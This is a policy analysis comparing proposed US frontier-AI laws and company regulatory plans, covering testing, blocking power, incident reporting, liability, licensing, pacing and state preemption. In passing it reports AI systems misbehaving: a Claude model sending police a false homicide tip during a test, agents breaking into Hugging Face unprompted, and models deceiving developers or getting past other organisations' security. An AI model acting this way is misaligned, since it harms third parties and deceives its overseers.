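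"Imminent" may be the most restrictive word in the bill. A model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen over the next year would pose a grave risk, but a judge might not consider it an imminent one. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". Court enforcement was one of the framework's options, but a reader of the June text would have expected officials to be able to act on risks that were not yet imminent.

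The bill would also have barred any other department, agency or officer from suspending a model. Anthropic had reason to want this, because in June an export-control order froze its most powerful models overnight. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The clause is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer wants a law partly to protect itself from improvised government action. It might not have prevented the June order, which came from the Commerce Department itself. Hashim argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model.

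Under Hassabis's proposal, the standards body would at first have no power to block releases. Developers would voluntarily share models with it up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its tests were "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. Hassabis did not say who would decide whether the tests met that standard. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories, a power that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposed in June.

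### Incidents, fines and lawsuits

The summer's incidents showed a gap in OpenAI's June text, which would have required companies to report critical incidents only when they involved "deployed models". In September Lehane added a duty for accidents during development or testing. If a model got past another organisation's security without permission and reached its protected systems or data, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. He also wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards worked.

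Anthropic's definition has a similar gap. Its framework counts four things as critical safety incidents: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident would count only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe. The definition also doesn't clearly cover an incident Anthropic disclosed in October, in which a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide during a test.

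The framework would give developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In June, Anthropic proposed no shorter deadline for emergencies. Its October bill would have given evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk.

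Vague definitions can delay such duties for years. Khan cites a 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, officials still had not settled how to define the attacks that companies must report. OpenAI did not define "critical safety incident" or "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability depend on these terms.

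Anthropic was more specific than OpenAI about penalties. Its proposal would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about safety and let the agency seek fines that rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic gave no percentage, so the fines could be trivial or severe. OpenAI asked for "enforceable consequences" without saying what they should be. It also opposed blanket protection from lawsuits for severe harms. Khan considers liability the provision that would make the others effective, but OpenAI did not say who could sue, how careful a developer must be, or whether obeying the law would count as a defence.

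### The aviation model

Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA gets its authority from Congress and its money mainly from taxes on tickets, cargo and fuel. Manufacturers cannot sell a new type of airliner for passenger service until the FAA has certified the design. The agency can also ground a fleet by emergency order, which airlines can challenge in court afterwards. Under Anthropic's October bill, officials would have had to win in court before acting.

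The comparison with aviation has other weaknesses. Engineers understand in detail how a wing fails, and they can test one until it breaks. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a language model, since a model that passes a thousand tests may still fail in a situation nobody thought to try. Certifying a new aircraft type usually takes five to nine years, while developers release new models months apart. An AI regulator would need much faster methods than the FAA's and would have less scientific knowledge to base them on.

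The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX also shows the risk of relying on the industry's experts. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. A flight-control system that FAA officials had not fully understood then pushed down the noses of two of the aircraft, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress tightened the certification rules in 2020. AI regulators would depend even more on the companies they regulate, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for those companies.

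### The stockbroking model

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026), and it can pay experts more than a government agency can. Its power comes from a 1938 law that allowed brokers to regulate themselves under SEC supervision.

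ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* (2026) quotes an earlier proposal by Mark Thomas in Lawfare. Thomas pointed out that almost every major laboratory already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates risk management, but that the forum lacked "statutory authority, mandatory membership, and government oversight". Hassabis's proposal for a standards body includes federal oversight but would leave compulsory testing for later.

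The comparison with FINRA is weaker still because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can discipline one without risking much of its budget. If five AI laboratories paid equal shares, each would supply a fifth of the standards body's income. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold most of the board's seats. That would help keep the board's decisions independent, but it wouldn't protect the body's income. A compulsory fee fixed by law would do more to protect it.

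A private body with blocking power would also face a constitutional problem. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Courts might similarly require a government official to review an AI standards body's decision to take a model off the market before that decision took effect. The government would then make the final decision, as Amodei wanted, and the industry would mainly be paying for the testing.

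Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite a Bloomberg report that, within three days of his essay, the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly involved in developing the plan.

### The nuclear model

In February 2026, Altman suggested that the world "may need something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. At the G7 summit in June, he spoke to leaders about the idea of an international forum. His July article described a body that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to those who "participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global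 AI standards* (2026) adds that he cited global aviation rules and international financial standards as models.

The IAEA began work in 1957 under a treaty, and its member states pay for it. Most countries accept its inspections because they have promised, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to build nuclear weapons. In return they get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Altman's forum would offer a similar bargain, with access to AI as the reward. But the reward loses its value if countries can download a nearly equivalent model from a developer outside the forum.

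AI training would also be harder to inspect than plutonium production. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a plant that makes it is difficult to hide. They could find a large data centre, but they could not tell from outside what its owner was training there, and anyone who stole a finished model could copy it in minutes.

The comparison with the IAEA is weakest for the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based. Both are among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and these countries accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. The IAEA also cannot force a government to obey. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, which failed to stop North Korea from leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

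Altman did not explain how his forum would do better. The think tank Brookings argued in *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that leaders should accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help set the standards and the results are enforceable. Altman wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026). Amodei thinks nuclear materials may become the better comparison for AI, perhaps soon, but that in June it was too early to regulate on that basis.

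### Meta, Microsoft and open models

Other large companies have mostly reacted to these plans. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI head, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed Hassabis's proposal, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis's rivals also praised him, including Altman, Musk and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. His essay began with voluntary testing, which made it easier to agree on than a bill would have been. Axios reported in July that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was working on a memo, but Meta does not seem to have followed with a plan of comparable detail.

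Most of these plans work poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Khan notes that OpenAI's incident reporting would miss most of these models, because a developer cannot see how people use a model they have downloaded. Anthropic's remedy of restricting access to a released model would also fail, so any check on open models has to come before release.

Hassabis proposed testing open and closed frontier models alike, whatever country they came from, and giving open-source representatives seats on the board. OpenAI was more protective of open models. Lehane warned against turning frontier safety rules into "open-weights policy by another name", and OpenAI signed an industry letter supporting American open models. Lehane argued that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier, but in the same post he expected open models to approach the existing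 frontier. A law based on capabilities would have to cover any that reached it.

### What no company asks for

None of the four plans would give victims a new right to sue, require developers to buy insurance, or make executives subject to prison, and none specifies an amount for fines. All four also use a narrow concept of safety. Khan observes that OpenAI's blueprint leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which are the subjects of most existing AI regulation. Anthropic published a separate policy framework on job losses, but its proposed duties for developers cover only catastrophic risks.

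The plans set no fixed limit on how fast capabilities may grow, although Amodei added speed limits to his outline in November. OpenAI and Hassabis left it to institutions to arrange a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

The proposals would not require companies to get permission before training a model or using it internally. The certified assessors proposed by OpenAI and the evaluators proposed by Anthropic would examine some internal models and report on them, but their approval would not be required. Aviation law is stricter, because a manufacturer needs the FAA's permission even to test-fly a prototype. Companies have already lost control of unreleased models, and a test just before release is too late to prevent that.

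## How the advocates' and legislators' rules differ

Of the five bills by legislators that come closest to what safety advocates want, only the SAFE AI Act would clearly have officials test a model before its developer uses it internally. The advocates' coalition endorsed none of the bills by name in its September letter to the Senate, but it did demand standards set by government, independent evaluation before both internal and public use, and freedom for states to go further.

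### Bills that make officials the testers

The oldest of the five is the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It is meant to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later regulation. The Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for dangers such as loss of control. Some of the tests would be classified. A developer that released a model without meeting its obligations under the testing programme would pay at least $1 million a day, according to ObjectSecurity, a security company.

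Those obligations are to take part and to hand over information. The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer could take part, get an alarming result and release the model anyway. It also defines deployment as giving outsiders access, so it does not cover internal use.

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The U.S. Senate text also calls for options if superintelligence seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". This order would suit Romano, who complained that Congress legislates before it looks at the evidence. But if the bill passed in early 2027, the plan might not arrive until early 2028, and Congress would then have to pass a second law.

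Mark Warner wrote two bills in 2026. The July bill, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) their model weights at least 21 days before release. A company that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The text published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) covers any model that shows, "or could be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The modification wording matters for open models because anyone who downloads one can often remove its safeguards.

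His September bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, is the one Ted Cruz blocked. Its safety board and enforceable standards bring it much closer to the coalition's letter than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is. It would also more than double the access period, to 45 days.

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) comes from House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, a draft text on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues describe its main provisions. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, internal or external. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.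 Developers would be liable for certain harms, and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Maloy puts it more mildly, saying she wants developers to "show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts and the relevant committees for comments, so the text may change a good deal.

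On paper, SAFE meets all of the coalition's demands. A minor objection is that a government employee may not count as an independent evaluator, since a president who wanted to help or punish a company could pressure that employee. Outside organisations may also lack independence, because they may depend on the company for their income.

### Bills that rely on licensed outsiders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) began as the Great American AI Act, the draft that AI Now and its allies urged Congress to reject. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, rewrote the draft and introduced it in July 2026 as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Trahan has since revised the bill again. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, but Trahan says they are still talking.

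The July text sorts developers into three tiers, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, sets out:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an independent audit each year.
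- A "very large" developer, for which the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, must also keep a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess it continuously. About five companies would qualify.

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, explains that the auditor certifies that a company follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework would be adequate if followed. The verifier would cover what OpenAI's proposed audit leaves out, but only at the five largest developers. A new entrant with revenue of $400 million and a billion-dollar training budget would face the audit but not the verifier, even if its model were equally dangerous.

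Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the earlier draft. Any one of four triggers would qualify an event as a critical safety incident, and according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of them do not require any harm, so officials would hear about some near misses. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) lists a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day and emergency orders that the commerce secretary could issue against an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the AI industry.

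FRONTIER has the best-documented support among advocates. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, but still wanted improvements. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the first draft, endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed its effect on state law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Both groups later signed the September letter. Its leading demand was for binding standards set by government, which FRONTIER does not provide. Five months after Purser's praise, Hashim and colleagues called the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three leading ones because it lacks such standards.

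Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It also relies on independent verification organisations, but goes further than FRONTIER by requiring developers to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" and liked the idea of independent monitors inside them, but thought only a law could extend this monitoring to every company.

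### The bills beside the companies' plans

The table compares the five bills with OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's June framework. An asterisk marks subjects on which both sides now accept some duty, even if they disagree about the details. A dash means there is nothing definite to compare. The figures for FRONTIER are from July.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Warner (Sept.) | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER | Hawley–Blumenthal |
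|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the standard** | CAISI, with developers | Each developer | Board in Commerce | Government | Regulator in Commerce | Each developer; a verifier checks the largest | No standard yet |
| **Who tests*** | CAISI; certified assessors | Developer, then evaluator | Officials, with 45 days' access | Government evaluators inside companies | Verification organisations | Auditors and verification organisations | Energy Department |
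| **Blocking power** | None | Yes, form left open | — | Yes | No release without approval | Emergency orders | Only against developers that do not take part |
| **Use inside the company** | Assessed periodically | Evaluator has access | — | Tested beforehand | Licence applies to release | — | Not restricted |
| **Liability** | No blanket immunity | No new right to sue | — | For models' unintended acts against third parties | — | — | — |
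| **Pacing** | CAISI informs policymakers | None in June; speed limits in November outline | No direct rule | CAISI can require limits | No direct rule | No direct rule | No direct rule |
| **Incident reports*** | No fixed deadline | 15 days | Fixed deadlines | Required | — | 72 hours | — |
| **Penalties*** | "Enforceable consequences" | Fines that rise with revenue | — | Civil penalties | — | Up to $1 million per violation per day | At least $1 million a day |
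| **Start** | When CAISI has the staff | Evaluator within 6 months | — | Mostly after 18 months; emergency orders almost at once | — | — | Plan due within 360 days |

Both sides now want outsiders to examine the largest developers, incidents to be reported, and rule-breakers to be fined. They also agree on a larger role for the Commerce Department, except for Hawley and Blumenthal. The companies disagree with each other on blocking power. Anthropic accepts it in some form, but OpenAI's written plan does not include it. The companies differ from SAFE mainly on who writes the standard and what happens before release.

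Agreement on fines may also mean less than it seems. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about $55 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would take less than 2 per cent of its revenue, and $100,000 a day less than 0.2 per cent. The $1 million fine would take about 90 per cent of the daily revenue of an entrant earning $400 million a year. Flat daily fines are therefore weakest against the companies with the most capable models, unless officials can count many violations at once. Anthropic's idea of fines that rise with worldwide revenue would work better than the bills' fixed amounts if Congress set the percentage high enough.

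FRONTIER's figure is a maximum, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal figure is a minimum. A lenient official could fine a company one dollar under the former.

### A dangerous capability found in March

Suppose a developer's own tests show on 1 March that its new model can break into hospital networks without human help. The developer wants its engineers to start using the model on 15 March and plans to release it on 1 June. It published its last six-monthly risk report on 1 January.

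Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company decides whether to start on 15 March, guided by its own safety framework. It has no deadline for telling officials about the model's dangerous ability, because the ability is not an accident. An assessor certified by CAISI would examine the model at the next periodic assessment, but OpenAI didn't specify how often these would take place. CAISI would evaluate the model before its release in June and could recommend changes, but the company could publish its reasons for disagreeing and go ahead. If the company had broken its own framework, the annual auditor might find out. The blueprint calls for "enforceable consequences", and the penalty would depend on how Congress had defined them. If the model broke into a hospital in April, Lehane's September addition would require the company to notify the hospital promptly.

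Khan points out that the blueprint's evaluations and audits depend on methods that do not exist yet. If nobody had developed them by March, the company's own judgement would be the only check.

Anthropic's framework also leaves the decision about 15 March to the company. Its next risk report would be due by 1 July, a month after the planned release, although an evaluator with access to the company's most capable models could find the problem sooner. If the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards, one of Anthropic's options would let an agency seek fines, a ban on further releases or limits on a model already in use. A company that played down the finding in its report would risk a fine for misleading the public.

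The bill that Anthropic circulated in October would be slower to stop the model. The evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to report an imminent risk, and the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a judge to order a halt. The halt would last 45 days, and a serious risk that was not imminent would not justify one. Bot Mutiny relays Politico's observation that the bill's language mirrors California's AI laws, including SB 53. The definitions in those laws determine which risks companies must plan for and report, while a similar definition in the bill would limit when the government could act.

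With SAFE fully in force, government evaluators would test the model before 15 March, and the model would have to meet the government's standards. If the company started without meeting these requirements, it would face civil penalties, and it would be liable if the model then attacked a hospital. The commerce secretary could also block the June release.

But most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, the company could start using the model that month much as it could today, and could do the same with later models until September 2028. The secretary's emergency power would exist almost from the beginning, but it would be of little use if the secretary did not know a dangerous model existed, and the inspectors and reporting duties through which the secretary would learn about the model might not be in place yet. Congress could easily fix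 this by starting the reporting duties on the same date as the emergency power.

MONITOR is stricter than SAFE at release and looser before it. The licence applies to release, so it would not stop the engineers on 15 March. Before 1 June, a verification organisation would have to test the model and the regulator would have to approve it. If the regulator had not decided by then, the company could not legally release the model until it did.

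These texts differ mainly in how they treat the eleven weeks between 15 March and 1 June. During those weeks, a company's engineers are likely to give the model more freedom than its customers will be able to give it. Of the four, only SAFE requires an official to look at the model before that period begins.

The texts also differ on what happens if officials don't decide on a model in time. OpenAI's blueprint lets the developer release it, while MONITOR does not. Congress switched from the first rule to the second for medicines in 1962. Under MONITOR's rule, however, an understaffed agency can keep a product off the market without deciding to ban it.

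### Liability for what a model does

SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The break-in at Hugging Face closely fits that description, because nobody had asked the agents to attack the company and it was not a customer that had accepted OpenAI's terms. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim usually has to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when even experts do not know what careful development looks like.

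The law professor Gabriel Weil argued for a stricter rule in a 2024 article on California's vetoed SB 1047, summarised by Longterm Wiki. The bill would have shielded a developer from liability if it reasonably but wrongly concluded that its model had no dangerous capabilities. Weil thought this relied too much on companies' self-assessments. He argued that developers should bear the remaining risk of harm even if they take every precaution the law lists, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe.

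A hypothetical AI model has a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in damage. An extra safeguard, which no regulation mentions, would cost $20 million and cut that chance to 2 per cent, reducing the expected damage by $30 million. The company would buy the safeguard if it had to pay for any damage whatever precautions it took, but not if the law excused any company that completed a fixed list of precautions. Making companies pay regardless of their precautions can therefore lead them to take ones that regulators have not thought of. It would also remove the legal advantage that the company in the March example gained from testing its model less thoroughly.

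SAFE's wording was only days old in early December, so companies had had little time to respond to it, but they had objected to similar rules before. During the debate over SB 1047, Meta and other developers complained that the bill would hold them responsible for what other people did with their models. This objection is strongest for open models. A hospital that gave an agent its passwords and didn't supervise it might also deserve part of the blame for what followed.

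Advocates can reply that SAFE covers only a model's unintended actions, not everything its users do. If a criminal orders a model to attack a hospital, the attack is intended, so SAFE would not cover it. But it will be hard to decide whether SAFE applies when a user gives an innocent instruction and the model does something terrible to carry it out, or when somebody has altered an open model. Congress would do well to specify who pays in those cases, or courts will spend years deciding.

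Like ordinary product liability, SAFE's clause is limited by the fact that no company can pay out more than it is worth. As a partial answer, Weil has proposed in other work that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that a company pays for the catastrophe it risked while it still has the money. But judges would have to estimate how likely a break-in was to become a disaster, and experts' estimates would differ by a factor of a thousand.

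Liability could also discourage companies from reporting incidents honestly, since a report gives a victim's lawyers much of what they need. OpenAI's blueprint avoids this conflict by leaving liability vague, which protects the company more than the reporting system. A mandatory reporting deadline, with a fine for concealing incidents, would be better. American aviation has a milder version of this. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake can usually avoid an FAA penalty, but an injured passenger can still sue.

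### Licences

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman himself suggested an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Two years later he told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint follows the later position.

The companies' best argument is that a regulator using immature tests will stop many safe models for every dangerous one. Suppose officials test 100 models, of which 2 are dangerous. Their tests catch 90 per cent of the dangerous models but also wrongly fail 10 per cent of the safe ones. About 12 models would fail, of which about 10 would be safe. If wrongly delaying a safe model costs society $200 million, the licence costs nearly $2 billion. Compared with releasing all the models, the licence pays for itself only if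 each dangerous model it stops would have done more than about $1.1 billion in damage.

Advocates would say that this is a low bar for the harms they have in mind, and on those figures they are right. The damage Amodei fears from a swarm of agents is more than a hundred times greater. The objection is much stronger for models that could do only modest harm, so which models need a licence matters at least as much as whether licences are required at all. Better tests would also weaken the objection. If officials wrongly failed only 1 per cent of safe models, the damage needed to justify licensing would fall to about $110 million.

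Companies also worry about secrecy. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports critics' objection that the Great American AI Act's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets and private records. Officials already handle such information from drug makers and arms companies, and a federal employee who leaks a trade secret can go to prison. This answers the objection better for SAFE than for MONITOR or FRONTIER, because private verifiers are not federal employees, and some may work for several rival laboratories. Those two bills would need confidentiality rules at least as strict as those for civil servants.

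A licensing law can still give the company a legal remedy. Stan reports that the Senate's September draft would have let the government block a model and the company then challenge the decision in federal court. Under Anthropic's October bill, officials would have to win in court before blocking a model. The order determines whether the model is available during the court case. If the model is open, a ruling against it may come too late to matter, but if it stays on the company's servers, the government could still win in time to limit the damage.

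Klobuchar insisted that any Senate agreement require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. If licences had been based on the companies' own test results, officials could have refused one but would have had few independent grounds for doing so.

### Rules on speed

The advocates and legislators have proposed three levels of pacing, the mildest of which is a disclosure rule. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to tell the federal government how much they use AI to develop new models. The rule would not slow companies down, but officials would learn how much of the work humans still do.

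In July, Schiff proposed a stronger measure, a bill with Republican and Democratic sponsors that would let companies agree to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models. Their only purpose would have to be reducing security risks, and they would have to give written notice beforehand (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). The sponsors modelled the bill on a law that has let companies share information about cyberattacks for a decade. It is close to the narrow antitrust waiver that Amodei asked for two months later. The bill would not require a slowdown, and it covers only deployment, so companies that agreed to hold back a model could keep training the next one.

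Only SAFE would make pacing compulsory. CAISI could require developers to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Amodei's November outline also included speed limits, so on this point Anthropic is closer to SAFE than to OpenAI's blueprint. SAFE's wording leaves open who would set the bounds. If companies choose their own and CAISI can only enforce their choice, a company could set a limit it never expected to reach.

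Either kind of limit would be hard to set well. A developer cannot be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained it, so it might break a limit on capabilities by accident. Officials can measure inputs such as computing power in advance, but better methods get more out of the same chips. If a company is allowed to double its computing power each year while its methods become three times as efficient, its effective computing power grows sixfold each year. CAISI would have to keep tightening the limit to hold the pace steady, and each time it would need to know how much more efficient the methods had become.

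Advocates of pacing cannot dismiss the worry about Chinese competition, but SAFE would let CAISI adjust the limits on the industry's pace. Officials could loosen them if a foreign rival came close, or tighten them after an accident without waiting for Congress. Opponents of a powerful regulator will dislike that flexibility because one official's estimate of the Chinese threat could decide how fast an entire industry moves.

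The rule on human oversight may prove the more practical of the two, because officials could apply it without forecasting capabilities. They could ask who reviewed an experiment, who could stop it, and how many of an AI researcher's decisions a person had checked. They would still need to see inside the company to trust the answers, so it would be sensible to bring the kind of disclosure Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed into force first, well before SAFE's 18 months are up.

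## Should a federal law override the states?

The three strongest AI bills of December 2026 would all leave stricter state laws in force. Safety advocates like the bills better for that, but it probably makes the bills harder to pass. Over the previous two years, the supporters of most federal AI proposals had wanted to override state law, with or without new federal rules in return.

### Why preemption is the usual price

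A company that faces no state laws has little to gain from a federal one. Once several states have passed laws, Congress can offer the industry a single set of rules, as it did for carmakers in the 1960s. Preemption also attracts legislators who dislike regulation, because they can vote for new federal duties while removing state ones. A bill's sponsors need 60 votes in the Senate and can rarely get them without these legislators. The Senate negotiators' draft of September 2026 offered this trade by combining preemption with its blocking power.

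The clearest example of the bargain is in the House, where the Republican Jay Obernolte accepted compulsory transparency and auditing in exchange for broad preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill with preemption. Lori Trahan finally agreed, and wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the result a true compromise that everyone hates.

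The Fortune opinion article *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) warned that the dispute over whether to override state laws could block a federal law the country needs. The same kind of dispute stalled oil spill legislation before the Exxon Valdez accident.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

OpenAI asked for preemption in a letter to the White House on 13 March 2025. In it, Lehane (2025) proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership in which AI companies would share what they knew about their models with the federal government. In return, they would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as California's vetoed SB 1047. They would not have had to accept any compulsory federal rules in exchange. Lehane also complained that 781 AI bills had been introduced in the states that year, but that figure covers bills on every AI subject, and most bills never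 become law.

Two months later, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate can pass such bills by a simple majority, so the moratorium's supporters did not have to offer Democrats anything for it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that help the industry. Supporters tried shortening it to five years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

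The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, called the moratorium "an atypical overreach". When Congress overrode state rules on aviation or medical device safety, it created federal rules to replace them, but the moratorium would have created none.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn. On 17 November, news broke that they were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump publicly backed the idea the next day. The leaders dropped the plan within weeks, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported.

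Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and without a federal statute the Justice Department has a weaker case. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers keep pigs, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states.

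The order also called for a legislative proposal, and the White House published its framework on 20 March 2026. Senator Mark Warner replied the same day that it took some steps in the right direction but "lacks significant substance" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework*, 2026).

Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. A document from Trahan's office, cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards, but state legislatures could not have added to them.

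In July the two sponsors replaced this clause with a narrower one in the FRONTIER Act, and by December Trahan's revised version no longer overrode stronger state laws. Obernolte had wanted preemption from the start and did not join that version, though he may have had other reasons.

### What the state laws require

The three main state laws share most of their structure. Each covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026.

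| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published safety plan** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days; 24 hours if it threatens death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Independent audit** | Not required | Not required | Required for large developers |
| **Ownership details filed with the state** | No | Yes | Yes |
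| **Highest fine per violation** | $1 million | $3 million for repeated violations | $3 million for repeated violations |

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have barred the release of models posing certain risks. The governor negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law relies on disclosure, as California's does. All three states also left out the liability provisions that had made SB 1047 controversial.

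A company can obey these laws without revealing much. Bullock cites Elon Musk's xAI, which met California's requirements with a "barebones" plan describing its precautions in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand a better one. New York's financial regulator can write more detailed rules, but Illinois gave no agency explicit power to do so.

Several states have considered going further on auditing. California legislators took up bills on independent assessment and auditors in 2026. An earlier California bill, SB 813, proposed that private bodies chosen by the state attorney general certify models, and that certified developers receive some legal protection. Virginia considered licensing independent verifiers but decided to study the idea instead.

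### Reverse federalism

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (15 July 2026), Lehane explained how state laws that "mirror one another" could become a national standard in practice before Congress acted.
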